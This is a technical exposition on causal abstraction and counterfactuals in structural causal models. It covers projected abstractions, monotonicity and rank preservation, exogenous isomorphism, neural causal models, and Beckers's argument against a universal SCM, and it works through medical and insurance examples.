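The four rows are equally common among patients who took the drug. If we keep the brand, the probability of recovery under X = 1 is 1 for those who recovered and 0 for those who did not. If we redraw the brand, it is 1/2 for both groups. Both conventions give a recovery rate of 1/2 when the clinic makes everyone take the drug, so they give the same results for every intervention on the whole population.

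The answer depends on what "make the patient take the drug" means at the low level. More information about the clinic would not settle this, since we already know every patient's outcome with each brand. Keeping the brand is the natural reading for a patient who took the drug anyway, because the supposition changes nothing. Redrawing the brand is more natural if we imagine the clinic starting again and dispensing the drug from its usual stock.

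However, a high-level SCM cannot represent redrawing. If a unit already has X = 1, replacing the equation for X with the constant 1 does not change the unit's solution. Every SCM with the variables X and Y therefore gives probability 1 for the patient who took the drug and recovered. A probability of 1/2 would require the same unit to have different outcomes when X = 1 occurs naturally and when someone forces it.

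The high-level model Y = X and V also fits a second clinic, where half the patients recover on either brand and the other half on neither. There, the abstract invariance condition holds, and keeping and redrawing always give the same answer. The high-level model is the same for both clinics, so we need the low-level model to find out whether the choice of convention matters.

### Projected abstractions

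*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* proposes how to define high-level counterfactuals when the abstract invariance condition fails. It translates a high-level intervention into a *soft* low-level one, which draws the low-level value from a distribution instead of fixing it. The resulting high-level models, called *projected abstractions*, move the detail that τ discards into the exogenous variables.

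In the main example, two insurance companies offer three plans. Insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under plans 1 and 3, and 10 per cent under plan 2. The high-level model merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" and calls plan 3 "expensive". Among customers with a cheap plan, 80 per cent of those at the first company and 20 per cent of those at the second have plan 1. Setting the plan to "cheap" is ambiguous because it could mean plan 1 or plan 2, which have different approval rates.

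The algorithm constructs the high-level model in four steps:

1. Start with all the exogenous variables of M_L and their distribution, and use the clusters as the high-level variables.
2. Split each low-level variable into an observed part, which the high-level model keeps, and a hidden part, which contains the lost detail. Here the observed part is "cheap" or "expensive", and the hidden part says which cheap plan it is. A function δ puts the two parts back together.
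3. Make the hidden parts exogenous. Each has the distribution of the low-level values given the high-level value, the variable's direct causes, and any hidden causes it shares with other high-level variables.
4. For each high-level equation, use δ to reconstruct the low-level inputs, apply the low-level equations, and translate the result with τ.

For customers of the first company, choosing a cheap plan now means getting plan 1 with probability 0.8 and plan 2 with probability 0.2, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The approval rate for the second company's customers is 0.26. If 70 per cent of customers belong to the first company, the overall rate is 0.596.

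The company therefore affects approval in the high-level model even when we hold the plan at "cheap", although it has no effect in the low-level model once we fix the exact plan. To handle interventions on the company correctly, the hidden part needs a separate draw for each company. If we used a single draw based on the customer's original company, we would get the wrong mixture of plans when the customer is moved to the other company.

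Step 3 includes shared hidden causes for a similar reason. Suppose the data record each customer's hospital instead of their insurer, and the insurer determines the hospital. If we ignored the insurer, we would get an approval rate of 0.5 instead of 0.74 for the first hospital's customers, although the customers and their plans are the same as before.

The paper redraws the variable's value instead of keeping the value it would have taken naturally, for two reasons. The natural value might be outside the merged group, as when a customer with an expensive plan would have to choose a cheap one. It also depends on causes that researchers usually cannot observe, so using it can add hidden confounding and make the high-level quantities harder to estimate. The paper draws once for each high-level value in a query, so if two parts of the query both set the plan to "cheap", they use the same draw.

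According to Theorem 1 in the paper, the algorithm's model is consistent with M_L for every high-level counterfactual query. This is too strong under the paper's own convention, and the first clinic is a counterexample. The algorithm gives each patient there a hidden brand, drawn independently of the brand they actually took, and this hidden brand determines recovery whether the patient takes the drug naturally or by force. The high-level model therefore gives probability 1 that a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered if forced to take it. The paper's low-level translation gives 1/2, because it uses the actual brand for the observed outcome and a new draw for the forced treatment. The proof equates the two models' units even though a patient's hidden brand can differ from the actual one.

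We can restore the agreement in the clinic by changing the translation so that patients who took the drug keep their brand and only the others get a random one. The brand each patient would have under X = 1 is then still decided by a fair coin flip, independent of whether they took the drug and of which brand they respond to. This matches the distribution in the algorithm's model, so all of that model's counterfactuals are correct. The original translation is also correct for queries that only compare forced values, such as whether a patient would recover if forced to take the drug but not if prevented from taking it.

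The paper's image experiments do not test the disputed kind of query. They use coloured handwritten digits, where 0s are usually red and 5s usually cyan, and the query is what images of 5s would have looked like if the digit had been 0. The correct answer is mostly cyan 0s. A model that sampled the lost detail could produce such images even if its representation of each image had only two possible values. But this query sets the digit, which the model does not merge with anything, so keeping and redrawing give the same result.

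The algorithm needs the full low-level model, including its equations and the distribution over its units. Researchers who have only data also need a causal diagram, and can answer only the queries that the diagram and the data together determine. Kroeger and colleagues add that projected abstractions require extra assumptions about the soft interventions and determine the answers to fewer queries.

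Low-level interventional distributions are not enough to run the algorithm, because low-level models that share them, such as the no-effect and reversal models, can lead to high-level models with different counterfactuals.

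## Can assumptions about mechanisms replace a mapping of units?

An assumption about mechanisms can replace a unit map if it leaves only one counterfactual distribution that fits the experiments. Suppose we know the results of every experiment on the high-level variables but have no access to the low-level units. A high-level model that fits these results and satisfies the assumption then has the correct counterfactuals, provided that the system's high-level variables satisfy it too. An assumption that holds for the low-level variables can fail for the high-level ones after τ merges some values or drops some of the variables.

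### Effects in one direction

Monotonicity means that a treatment never moves the outcome in the unwanted direction. For a binary treatment and outcome, it rules out the response type "harmed", whose share is a − t, so t = a. Then b − a of the units are helped and 1 − b never recover. If we assume instead that the treatment helps nobody, then t = b. In both cases t = min(a, b), the largest value consistent with the experimental data.

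Wu and Wang use the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that a treated unit with the outcome would not have had it without the treatment, and link it to the "but for" test in law. If treated and untreated units have the same mix of response types, this probability equals 1 − t/b, which under monotonicity becomes (b − a)/b. Wu and Wang also list other assumptions about the joint distribution. One is that the two potential outcomes are independent, which implies t = ab. Another is a copula, a function that combines marginal distributions into a joint one.

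All these assumptions give exact answers, even when the assumptions are false. In the smoking model, 10 per cent of people would get cancer if they did not smoke, and 34 per cent would if they did.

| Assumption | Share with cancer either way | Probability that a smoker's cancer required smoking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.1 | 0.706 to 1 |
| Smoking never prevents cancer | 0.1 | 0.706 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 0.034 | 0.9 |
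| Full low-level model | 0.052 | 0.847 |

Monotonicity fails here because 4.8 per cent of people in this artificial model would get cancer only if they did not smoke.

Monotonicity also works for several ordered doses. Each unit then responds from some dose upwards or never responds, so trials of every dose determine all the shares. When treatments have no single order, monotonicity may only narrow a share to a range. Suppose 40 per cent of voters would vote yes with no advertisement, 60 per cent with either advertisement alone and 80 per cent with both, and adding an advertisement never turns a yes into a no. The share who would vote yes whichever single advertisement they saw is then between 40 and 60 per cent. It is 40 per cent if each advertisement alone persuades a different 20 per cent of voters, and 60 per cent if the same 20 per cent respond to either one and another 20 per cent need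 both. Without monotonicity, the range would be 20 to 60 per cent.

### Outcomes that reveal the noise

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations Y = f(X, U) in which, for each value of the causes X, each outcome Y comes from exactly one value of the noise U. Anyone who knows f can therefore work out U from X and Y, so abduction gives a single value of U instead of a distribution.

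The simplest case is additive noise, Y = g(X) + U, which implies

Y_1 − Y_0 = g(1) − g(0).

This removes every response type in which the effect differs from the average. A trial measures the average effect, so we can add it to an untreated patient's outcome to get their outcome with the treatment. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' class also includes equations in which the treatment changes the spread of outcomes, Y = l(X) + s(X)·U with s(X) > 0. Suppose a blood marker has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 without treatment, and a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5 with it. An untreated patient at 120 is two standard deviations above the mean. With the treatment they would still be two standard deviations above the mean, which is 100.

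Invertibility is not enough by itself. If Y is binary, U must be binary too, and for each value of X the equation either copies U or reverses it. The coin example's no-effect model (Y = U) and reversal model (Y = X xor U) are both invertible. An invertible model therefore contains either the two response types that the treatment does not affect or the two that it does, and when half of the patients recover in every experiment, we cannot tell which.

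Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactuals have a single answer if U is independent of X and f is strictly monotone in U. The direction has to be the same for every value of X, because the reversal model is increasing in U when X = 0 and decreasing when X = 1. Under these conditions, two units never change places in the ranking of outcomes. For a continuous outcome, a unit with outcome y under x would have had the outcome

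y′ = F_x′⁻¹(F_x(y))

under x′, where F_x(y) is the share of the population with an outcome of at most y under x. This is the rank preservation that Wu and Wang discuss. Experiments supply F_x directly, so we need the independence condition only if we have to estimate F_x from observations. If a hidden cause affects both X and Y, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues offer two alternatives. One is to measure variables that account for all the dependence between X and U. The other is to find an instrument, a variable that is independent of U and affects Y only through X. Their theorem requires the instrument to have a strong influence on X and at least as many values as X.

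A function that increases in the noise need not be monotone in the treatment. If Y = (1 + X)·U, the treatment raises the outcome for units with positive U and lowers it for units with negative U, but it preserves the units' ranking by outcome.

### Exogenous isomorphism

Two models over the same variables can have different exogenous variables and still agree on every counterfactual. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give a sufficient condition for this. They consider models without causal loops in which each endogenous variable V_i has its own exogenous variable U_i, and both may be vectors. Two such models are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and there is a function h_i for each variable such that

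- h_i is a one-to-one correspondence between the values of U_i in the two models;
- drawing a unit from the first model and applying all the functions h_i gives the second model's distribution over units;
- for almost every u_i and every state v, f_i⁽²⁾(v, h_i(u_i)) = f_i⁽¹⁾(v, u_i).

Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on all counterfactual distributions (Theorem 3.2). The proof goes through the variables in causal order. At each variable, if the noise terms correspond and the inputs are equal, the outputs are equal under any intervention. Each unit therefore has the same outcomes as its counterpart. Corresponding sets of units also have the same probability, so the counterfactual distributions are equal.

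This resembles the transfer result for a unit map τ_U when τ is the identity, but the conditions are stricter. The correspondence here must be one-to-one and hold for each equation separately, whereas a unit map may merge units and has to match only the final outcomes. Models can therefore agree on all counterfactuals without being isomorphic. For example, Y could depend on a coin flip in one model and on whether a four-sided die lands on an even number in the other. The two models have the same counterfactuals, but they aren't isomorphic because the coin has two values and the die has four.

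The no-effect and reversal models are not isomorphic, because h would have to satisfy x xor h(u) = u for both values of x, which means leaving u unchanged when x = 0 and reversing it when x = 1.

To use the theorem without access to units, we need assumptions under which any two models that fit the data are isomorphic. Chen and Du prove that such models are isomorphic within each of three classes, assuming that we know the causal order and the observational distribution, and that this distribution has a positive density everywhere.

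One assumption about mechanisms is that the model is invertible and its transports are known. A transport is the function that converts a variable's value under one setting of its causes into its value under another. Chen and Du acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify, and knowing a transport is already counterfactual knowledge.

*Invertible models with independent noise and Knothe–Rosenblatt transports.* Knothe–Rosenblatt transports match quantiles one component at a time, in a fixed order. Only one such transport exists between any two distributions with positive density.

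In *triangular monotonic models with independent noise*, each component of a variable depends on its own noise and on the noise of earlier components, and is strictly monotone in its own noise, always in the same direction. For a variable with one component, this is Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' condition.

Under the triangular condition, the counterfactuals can depend on the order of the components. Suppose two blood markers are independent and standard normal, both with and without a treatment. The treatment might leave them unchanged or rotate the pair by any angle, and all of these models are invertible. The triangular condition rules out the rotations. But if the treatment makes the markers correlated, changing which marker we put first changes the counterfactuals, and we cannot determine the correct order from the two distributions.

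Chen and Du tested the last class on two collections of 50 artificial datasets, each with three to eight variables. They trained neural networks on observations alone and measured the error in the predicted counterfactual outcomes. For one design on the first collection, the average error was 0.46. It rose to 0.79 when they reversed the causal order, to 0.67 without the triangular structure, and to 0.53 with dependent noise. The last increase is less certain because the 95 per cent intervals around 0.46 and 0.53 (±0.05 each) overlap. The systems that generated the data satisfied all the assumptions, so the experiment shows how much the error grows when the fitted model leaves out an assumption, not how often real systems satisfy it.

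### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables whose equations contain it, and a two-headed arrow between variables whose noise terms are dependent. If there is no arrow from X to Y, the treatment helps or harms no unit, so only the two unaffected response types remain. If there is an arrow, all four types are possible. If there is an arrow but no two-headed arrow between X and Y, each type makes up the same share of the units that naturally take the treatment as of the units that do not.

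This last restriction is a layer-three assumption that experiments on X and Y cannot check. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates it with a casino that has three slot machines, whose chances of winning on any day are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in some order. In a data scientist's model, the casino predicts each customer's choice and always gives that machine the 0.4 chance. Customers are equally likely to choose any machine, so each machine pays out 40 per cent of the time, whether customers choose it or someone assigns it to them. These results also fit a graph with a single arrow from choice to winning. But in the data scientist's model, customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60 per cent of the time on machine 0, whereas the single-arrow graph implies 40 per cent.

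In the example of the two-dose cancer drug, observations of treatment and recovery alone do not determine how many patients would recover if everyone took both doses. Xia and Bareinboim point out that the observations and the graph together do determine this if the high-level model also includes wealth, because we can then average the recovery rates of the wealthy half of patients (0.9) and the other half (0.1).

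The same graph settles a layer-three question because it lets us move information between groups of patients. Among the patients who did not take both doses, about 27 per cent are wealthy, so 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about 32 per cent, would have recovered with both. But the graph does not link the two outcomes of the same patient, so keeping wealth does not help with the probability that a patient who took both doses and recovered needed them. Out of every 1,000 patients, 288 wealthy and 2 other patients took both doses and recovered. Up to 32 of those wealthy patients and both of the others might have recovered anyway, so that probability is still anywhere from 0.883 to 1.

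### Searching for the highest and lowest answers

Neural causal models can be used to check whether a graph and a set of data determine the answer to a query. A neural causal model is an SCM whose equations are neural networks and whose exogenous variables are uniform random numbers. Two endogenous variables share an exogenous variable only where the graph allows their noise to be dependent. Xia and colleagues prove that every such model satisfies the graph's layer-three constraints, and that for any SCM with that graph, some neural causal model has the same counterfactual distributions.

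Their algorithm, NeuralID, trains two of these models. Both must reproduce the available observational and experimental data, but one maximizes the answer to the query and the other minimizes it. If the two answers are equal, the data and the graph determine the answer. In the coin example, the probability that a treated patient who recovered needed the treatment would be 0 in one model and 1 in the other, so NeuralID would report failure. With unlimited data and perfect training, the algorithm is correct for every query, graph and set of data.

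Xia and colleagues tested it in 32 settings, combining four queries, four graphs and two kinds of data (observations alone, or observations plus experiments on the treatment). The queries were the average effect, the effect on treated units, and two kinds of direct effect. When the query had a single answer, networks trained with a generative adversarial method estimated it with an error below 0.05, given enough samples, even when one variable had 16 dimensions. A version based on maximum likelihood often reported a single answer where none existed. None of the queries was for the share of units with the same outcome under both treatments, which is the quantity t that remains undetermined in the coin example.

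Xia and Bareinboim extend the method to abstractions. They replace the detailed graph with a graph of clusters, which has an arrow from one cluster to another if any member of the first has an arrow to a member of the second. A query is identifiable across the abstraction if any low-level model and high-level model that share this graph and agree on the translated data also agree on the query. Under the abstract invariance condition, they prove that a query is identifiable in this sense exactly when its translation is identifiable in the high-level model by ordinary methods. We can therefore translate the data with τ and run NeuralID at the high level, without a unit map.

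In their only counterfactual experiment across an abstraction, Xia and Bareinboim use the same kind of coloured digits as the experiments on projected abstractions and ask the same question: what would the cyan 5s have looked like as 0s? An ordinary conditional generator did not distinguish this query from a request for typical (red) 0s. A neural causal model that worked directly on the pixels produced some images that still resembled 5s. A model that first learned a representation of the images produced the expected cyan 0s most reliably. This comparison uses sample images, not error rates. They also trained the representation to be reversible, so the experiment does not test what happens when τ discards detail. Their numerical test, on nutrition data, does merge values, but its query is interventional.

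### Do the assumptions survive coarsening?

Let Y = X + U, where X is a binary treatment and U is standard normal noise independent of X. The equation is invertible, increasing in the noise and monotone in the treatment. Suppose the high-level model records only whether Y is greater than 1, and call this variable Z.

| U | Share of units | Z without treatment | Z with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
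| Above 1 | 0.159 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.341 | 0 | 1 |
| Below 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Invertibility is lost, because Z shows only which side of a threshold U lies on. Monotonicity remains, because no unit goes from 1 to 0. With a = 0.159 and b = 0.5, the joint distribution has t = min(a, b) = 0.159, which is correct. The formula t = min(a, b) is also correct for any other threshold.

The high-level model gives the right distribution, but its predictions about individuals can be less certain. An untreated patient with Y = 0.3 would have had Y = 1.3 with the treatment, so Z would certainly have been 1. If we know only that Z = 0 without the treatment, the probability that Z would have been 1 with it is 0.341/0.841, or about 0.41.

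Now suppose that the high-level model records whether Y is in a normal range between 0 and 1, and call this variable N.

| U | Share of units | N without treatment | N with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.341 | 1 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.341 | 0 | 1 |
| Below −1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |

The treatment moves some patients into the range and others out of it, so monotonicity fails too. It changes the status of 68 per cent of patients, and t = 0. In a trial, 34.1 per cent of patients would be in the range with the treatment and 34.1 per cent without it. Anyone who assumed monotonicity would wrongly conclude from these figures that t = 0.341 and that the treatment changes nobody's status.

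We can fix this without returning to the low-level units by recording whether Y is below, within or above the range. These three values keep the order of Y, so rank preservation still holds and the trial determines their joint distribution. We can merge "below" and "above" only after calculating the counterfactuals.

Dropping a variable can also break an assumption that held in the original model. Let X be 1 or 2, T = X·U_T and Y = T + U_Y, where the two noise terms are independent and standard normal. Each equation is invertible and increasing in its own noise term. Without T, the model becomes Y = X·U_T + U_Y, and neither noise term can be recovered from X and Y. Raising X from 1 to 2 changes Y by U_T, so individual effects have a variance of 1. A high-level model that assumed rank preservation would match the distribution of Y in every experiment on X but give a variance of about 0.68.

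### What experiments can refute

Combining experimental and observational data can sometimes refute monotonicity. A unit's actual outcome is always either Y_0 or Y_1, so if the treatment harms nobody, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between a and b. In the earlier example with a human doctor and an AI system, 87.5 per cent of patients survive when they choose for themselves, 88.75 per cent would survive if everyone used the AI system, and 93.75 per cent would survive if everyone saw the human. The observed rate is below both experimental rates, so neither option is at least as good as the other for every patient.

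Passing this test does not confirm monotonicity. In the reversal model all three rates are 1/2, yet the treatment harms half the population. Similarly, additive noise implies that the treatment shifts the distribution of outcomes without changing its shape, so a change in the spread would refute it. But a treatment that reverses the sign of a standard normal marker leaves the distribution unchanged and still violates the assumption. A trial alone cannot refute rank preservation for a continuous outcome, because we can match the quantiles of any two continuous distributions.

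These cases are consistent with Ibeling and Icard's result that experiments cannot verify an assumption strong enough to determine all counterfactuals. Such an assumption has to rest on knowledge of the mechanism, but that knowledge may be less detailed than a mapping of units. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug raises everyone's blood marker by about the same amount can accept monotonicity for "above the threshold" and reject it for "within the normal range" without knowing any patient's noise term.

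## Are counterfactuals well defined when the high-level model is only probabilistic?

A purely probabilistic model has no counterfactual distributions of its own. For each variable, it specifies a probability distribution conditional on the variable's direct causes. These distributions are enough to predict observations and the results of interventions, but they don't determine how one unit's outcomes under different interventions are related. Turning the model into a structural causal model (SCM) specifies that relationship. There are usually many ways to do this, and researchers disagree about whether one of them has to be right.

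### Abstraction between tables of probabilities

Rischel, in *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, treated causal models and the transformations between them as a category, a mathematical structure of objects and maps that we can chain together. Later papers call Rischel's kind of abstraction an *α-abstraction*. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, restate its three parts:

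- a set R of relevant low-level variables (the abstraction drops the others);
- a surjective map a from the variables in R to the high-level variables, which sorts R into clusters;
- for each high-level variable X′, a surjective map α_X′ from the values of its cluster to the values of X′.

These parts do not yet require the two models to agree about anything. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, point out that interventional consistency is a separate requirement, although a common one. Let X′ and Y′ be disjoint sets of high-level variables. Let μ be the low-level distribution of the cluster for Y′ under interventions on the cluster for X′, and let ν be the high-level distribution of Y′ under interventions on X′. The abstraction is consistent if, for all such pairs,

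α_Y′ ∘ μ = ν ∘ α_X′.

This is the commuting square for distributions again. With finitely many values, all four maps are matrices, so we can check consistency by comparing two matrix products. Each column of μ or ν gives the outcome probabilities under one intervention, and the α matrices contain only zeros and ones.

For example, suppose a painkiller comes in two doses and has these effects:

| Dose | No relief | Partial relief | Full relief |
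|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The high-level model records only whether a patient took the painkiller and whether they felt any relief. The probability of any relief is 0.3 without the drug and 0.6 at either dose, so a high-level model with these probabilities gives the right result for every dose.

Related definitions make the same kind of comparison. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) uses one diagram for both conditioning and intervening. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) proves that its categorical definition amounts to agreement between interventional distributions when applied to causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) relates α-abstraction to τ-abstraction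 because both compare distributions through an abstraction map, but this comparison leaves out Beckers and Halpern's unit map. D'Acunto and colleagues do include exogenous variables, and in the constructive case they add a second map between the exogenous variables of the two models.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, leave out exogenous variables. Their models consist of a graph and conditional probabilities, which a footnote says are enough because the paper does not consider counterfactuals. They also let the modeller specify how people carry out a high-level intervention by giving each low-level version a probability. If relief had probability 0.5 at the low dose and 0.7 at the high dose, the α-abstraction above would be inconsistent. But if "take the painkiller" means either dose with equal probability, the average probability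 of relief is 0.6, and Rischel and Weichwald's condition holds for this intervention.

One proposal is to measure how far a model is from reality with a guessing game. One player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the world or draw a result from the model. The other player sees the result and has to say how likely it is to be real. Each round has only one intervention, so a model could be impossible to tell from reality in this game and still have no counterfactual content.

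Suppose a patient took the painkiller and felt relief, and we want to know whether they would have felt relief without it. The first step in Pearl's procedure, abduction, updates the distribution over units, but the probabilistic model has already averaged over the units, so it has no such distribution to update. The model gives a 0.3 probability of relief without the painkiller, but that figure describes the whole population. The model doesn't determine whether this patient's relief with the drug should raise the figure, lower it or leave it unchanged.

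### One probabilistic model, many functional ones

Lorenz and Tull turn an SCM into a probabilistic model by averaging each equation over its noise term. They note that there are in general many ways to refine a probabilistic model into a functional one, which is an SCM where every endogenous variable has its own independent noise term. In their diagrams, a refinement replaces the box for a conditional probability with any equation and noise term that give the same probabilities. The no-effect and reversal models from the coin example both refine the model in which Y is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever X is.

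We can count how much freedom this leaves. The most general noise term for a variable is its response type. If its causes have n combinations and the variable has k values, there are kⁿ response types. Their probabilities add up to 1 and must match n(k − 1) known conditional probabilities, so

kⁿ − 1 − n(k − 1)

numbers remain free. For the high-level painkiller model, n = k = 2 and one number is free, the share t of patients who would feel relief either way. For the low-level model, with three doses and three degrees of relief, 20 numbers are free. For a single voter in the referendum, who may see any of four combinations of advertisements, 11 are.

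In the high-level painkiller model, t can be anything from 0 to 0.3. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the probability that a patient who took it and felt relief needed it is 1 − t/0.6, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. Beckers calls such probabilities "entirely unbounded" if we know nothing about the true refinement. That is correct for the coin example, where the range is 0 to 1, but the conditional probabilities often narrow the range, as they do here.

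### Counterfactual abstraction

Because of this freedom, Lorenz and Tull define counterfactual abstraction only between functional models. To ask a counterfactual question in their framework, we make one copy of a model's equations for each imagined situation. We draw a single unit, feed it into every copy, apply a different intervention to each copy, and record the outcomes we want.

A counterfactual abstraction consists of separate clusters of low-level variables and a map τ for each cluster. For every question of this form, two procedures must give the same joint distribution. In the first, we set the clusters to low-level values, run the low-level copies and translate the outcomes with τ. In the second, we translate the low-level values and then run the high-level copies.

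Lorenz and Tull start from queries that leave the values open, such as "what would relief be at one dose and at another?", and require the two models to agree for every choice of low-level values. Filling in particular values gives Xia and Bareinboim's query-by-query consistency. For a chosen list of high-level queries, this consistency holds exactly when the two models, the clusters and τ form an abstraction for those queries.

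They also introduce a stronger relation, *mechanism-level abstraction*, in which every high-level mechanism must match a specific part of the low-level model. They start from a constructive abstraction that compares interventional distributions. For each high-level variable, they collect the low-level variables that can influence its cluster without going through the clusters of its direct causes. In the version for probabilistic models, the abstraction extends to mechanisms exactly when no two of these collections overlap. The referendum meets this condition. If W affects Z, Z affects both X and Y, and the high-level model leaves out Z, the condition fails because Z is in the collections for both X and Y.

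This extra condition concerns only the graph, so it does not constrain counterfactuals. Suppose both levels have the same probabilistic model, in which Y is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever X is, and the maps leave everything unchanged. Every mechanism then matches, but we can still refine the low-level model into the no-effect model and the high-level model into the reversal model, which have opposite counterfactuals.

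The result changes if the abstraction also maps the exogenous variables and we can set them. The models then have to agree unit by unit, and agreement without any intervention requires the high-level distribution over units to be the pushforward of the low-level one. Counterfactuals therefore carry over between the models. But an ordinary constructive abstraction over these variables already imposes both conditions, so matching the mechanisms adds nothing.

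### Pearl and Dawid on hidden variables

Pearl's account assumes that when many refinements fit a probabilistic model, one of them is the true one. In the passages that Beckers collects, Pearl prefers Laplace's view that probabilities reflect ignorance of hidden details, and holds that counterfactuals can be defined only within that view. In a medical study, the exogenous variables stand for everything the researchers did not record, including each person's physiology, history and attitude. A counterfactual then always has a definite probability, even if the available data only narrow it to a range.

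According to Beckers, the statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that causal inference can do without counterfactuals, and that Pearl's account rests on metaphysical assumptions without empirical support. For example, each refinement of the painkiller model adds a value for the share t, and no experiment on the painkiller can favour one value over another. Dawid's alternative is a decision-theoretic approach, which uses the probabilities of outcomes under each available action. Someone deciding whether to take the painkiller based on the chance of relief needs only the probabilities of relief with and without it, 0.6 and 0.3.

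Both sides accept counterfactuals when the hidden variables are real. If a known gene determines who responds to a drug, then how a patient would have responded depends on that gene. They disagree about whether such variables always exist. Beckers quotes a remark by Pearl that a response variable may stand either for a unit's identity, such as a person's name, or for the unit's relevant characteristics. Attaching a response type to a name does not give the type any basis in the world. Relevant characteristics would, but only if some set of them determines the outcome without error. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez called this a very strong assumption of determinism, and an odd foundation for a general theory of causality.

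The dispute resumed in 2023 with papers on personalised medical decisions, one by Scott Mueller and Pearl and another by Dawid and Stephen Senn.

### Beckers's case against a universal SCM

Beckers agrees with Dawid that we should not invent hidden variables, and with Pearl that counterfactuals can have a general definition. He restricts his account to models that meet three conditions.

*Realism* requires every variable to stand for a property that we understand and know to exist, even if we can't observe it. Every combination of values must also make sense, so no variable can be logically tied to another.

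*Completeness* means that once we know the exogenous variables, no cause outside the model carries further information about the endogenous ones. This covers causes of a single variable as well as common causes, because either could affect a counterfactual.

*The Markov condition.* Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all the variables that it does not affect.

He admits that completeness is hard to establish in practice. It is most plausible for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

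Pearl assumes that we can always extend a probabilistic model into an SCM by adding exogenous variables. Beckers argues that sometimes there are no realistic variables to add, even in a deterministic world. In an example adapted from his proof, patients have one of four equally common genetic variants, and a coin toss decides who gets a drug. There are no further relevant differences between patients with the same variant.

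| Variant | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | does not recover | does not recover |
| B | recovers | recovers |
| C | does not recover | does not recover |
| D | does not recover | recovers |

A high-level model records only whether a patient has variant A. Among patients without it, a third recover without the drug and two thirds recover with it. To make this model deterministic, we would need a new variable W that separates variants B, C and D. Realism requires every combination of values to make sense, so W must also be able to vary among patients with variant A. But this would divide variant A into finer real kinds, and we assumed there are none. The high-level model is therefore irreducibly probabilistic, although the low-level model is deterministic.

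The argument depends on the ban on logical ties between variables. Without that ban, we could add the variant itself as an exogenous variable and have an SCM. A defender of Pearl can therefore accept the proof and reject the ban. The ban is easier to justify for variables that we want to set separately, and nobody proposes to set "has variant A" and "has variant B" independently.

Beckers considers two other replies. One is that no domain has a finest level of description. He doubts that anyone could show this, and does not want an account of counterfactuals to rest on it. The other is that the modeller chose bad variables. In a well-known example, a cue ball hits two other balls. Even if we know that the collision happened, whether one ball goes into its pocket is evidence about whether the other does. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum removes this dependence. Beckers answers that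 we have no independent criterion for a good choice, so finding realistic and complete variables does not guarantee that they form an SCM.

Coarse variables can also break the Markov condition. Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and Y and A are both copies of X. The high-level model replaces X with a variable that records only whether X is at most 40. Given that X is at most 40, the probability that Y differs from 10 is 39/40, but this falls to 0 once we learn that A is 10. Beckers's account of counterfactuals does not cover this model, and he does not know how to extend it to such cases.

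### Independent potential outcomes

For models that meet his conditions, Beckers proposes assuming that a variable's potential outcomes under different settings of its direct causes are independent. Each potential outcome gets its own exogenous variable, whose distribution comes from the matching row of the probability table. This selects exactly one of Pearl's possible refinements, so every counterfactual has a single probability.

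To apply the rule to a particular case, we make the intervention and then go through the other variables in causal order. A variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them change, we draw a new value from the variable's conditional probabilities given the new values of those causes. In the high-level painkiller model, a patient who took the drug and felt relief would have had a 0.7 probability of feeling no relief without it, because the new draw uses the ordinary probabilities for patients who take nothing.

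He favours independence because only one potential outcome is ever realised. The others are artefacts of writing the model with equations, so the actual outcome should carry no information about them. If the model is complete, any other refinement would add a dependence that has no basis in reality.

Dawid himself suggested the same assumption in 2000 for a model that includes every relevant background factor, and Beckers finds versions of it in several later papers. In one of them, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil consider a forced game of Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. If a player dies with the six-chamber gun and the outcomes of the two spins are independent, the probability that the player would have survived with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7. Without independence, the death rates of 1/6 and 1/7 are consistent with any value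 of that probability from 1/7 to 1. Independence is plausible here because the guns are separate random devices. It is harder to defend for two treatments that act on the same body, unless the model includes everything about the body that affects both outcomes.

Beckers proves that this rule is equivalent to one by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern. It agrees with his earlier rule on the usual counterfactual questions, but not on some others. Suppose a patient did not take the painkiller and felt no relief. What is the probability that they both would and would not have felt relief if they had taken it? Under the new rule it is 0, because both parts refer to the same potential outcome. Under the earlier rule, each part is a separate claim about chances, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

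### Inverting the abstraction map

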